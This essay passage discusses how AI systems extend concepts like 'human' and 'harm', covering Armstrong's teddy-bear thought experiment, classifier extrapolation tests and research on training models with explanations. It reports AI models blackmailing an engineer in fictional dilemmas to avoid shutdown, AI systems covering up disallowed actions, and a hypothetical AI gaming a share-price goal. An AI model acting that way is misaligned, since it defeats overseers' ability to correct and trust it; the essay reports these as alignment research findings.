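When a concept splinters, scientists can drop it if it no longer helps them predict anything. *Value generalisation 2*, a later essay, points out that this isn't acceptable for values. An AI that modelled the world atom by atom might not need the concept of a human to make predictions, but if its goal is to protect humans, it still needs some concept of whom to protect.

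Stuart Armstrong describes an AI that runs a company and aims to maximise the company's share price. It makes teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, that are somewhat sentient and work as assistants and companions. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders gain status from owning the only teddies in existence, as the AI had planned.

The share price no longer tracks what is good for shareholders, though one could still try to measure the latter. It is harder to judge whether making the teddies was right. Armstrong is uncomfortable about the brain tissue, but notes that the teddies aren't human and that people keep less sentient animals as pets. He would want to know whether the teddies suffer and what they prefer, and thinks he could decide either way.

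Separating the purposes that the word "human" serves helps a little. The teddies' human cells don't make them members of the species, but they may still need protection if they can suffer. They also manage their owners' social media accounts, so someone has to be responsible for what they post.

"Harm" is harder to apply. If a teddy's life is miserable, did the company harm it by making it? The counterfactual definition compares the teddy's well-being with the level it would have had if it had never existed, and there is probably no such level. The causal definition counts making the teddy as a harm if misery is a bad state in itself, but not if a bad state has to be worse than an earlier one.

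Armstrong also thinks people's verdicts may depend on which analogy they think of first. *Value generalisation 2* illustrates how descriptions affect verdicts with the old story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. The essay describes a test in which the AI model Claude 5 Fable was told about a small, pale fellow whom Diogenes judged too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human, without asking whether he might be a chicken. The essay concedes that people given the same description would probably have said the same, so the answer is weak evidence about the model. But the example shows that knowing a concept's purpose isn't enough if the description leaves out the features that matter.

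### Keeping several extensions open

According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, Armstrong's company planned to keep every extrapolation consistent with the training data and then choose a safe one. The first test problem used pictures of lions in the desert and huskies in the snow. A program trained on them could learn to distinguish the animals or the backgrounds, since either would fit the labels perfectly.

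In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman tried the approach on an image classifier trained on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days. The classifier separated the training images perfectly but failed on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels, and the images on which the two disagreed most made it obvious which one was detecting tanks.

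When nobody can tell which extrapolation is right, Armstrong suggests being conservative, for example by adding the logarithms of the candidate goals. Suppose a system has learned from videos of happy people, and its goal could be happy people or videos of them. It has 100 units of effort to divide between the two, and each unit produces one unit of result:

- 99 units for videos and 1 for people: ln 99 + ln 1 ≈ 4.6
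- 50 units for each: ln 50 + ln 50 ≈ 7.8

The even split scores higher, so the system makes many videos and makes many people happy. Neglecting either goal entirely would give the worst possible score.

Armstrong calls this "more a placeholder than a full method", and says it doesn't really work when the candidates are strictly opposed. If keeping a suffering teddy alive harms it on one interpretation and killing it harms it on another, no mixture satisfies both. He also thinks getting the right candidate onto the list may be harder than choosing from it.

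Purpose could help with both tasks. The pictures alone don't show whether the labels refer to lions or to sand. Someone who knows the program is meant to warn campers will think of lions and know that a missed lion is worse than a false alarm.

### Training with reasons

There is some indirect evidence that giving an AI reasons as well as examples helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on models from the AI company Anthropic that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained the ethics of its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

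The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as about 85 million tokens of transcripts with dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment, which suggests that it had learned something more general. But the advice had to be good, and when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

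The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the better transcripts may have differed in other ways. Good behaviour learned in training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never used blackmail but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, and argues that researchers need to study models' internals to anticipate how training will affect their alignment.

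All of this concerns how models behave, not whether they apply a concept correctly. A model could stop blackmailing people and still have no good answer about the teddies. A more direct experiment would train one model on labelled examples of harm and another on the same examples with an explanation of why each label matters, then ask both about Tom's wrist. Philosophers disagree about this case, so the researchers couldn't just mark the answers right or wrong, but they could check whether either model's response included the point that the answer depends on whether someone is deciding how to act or deciding who should pay.
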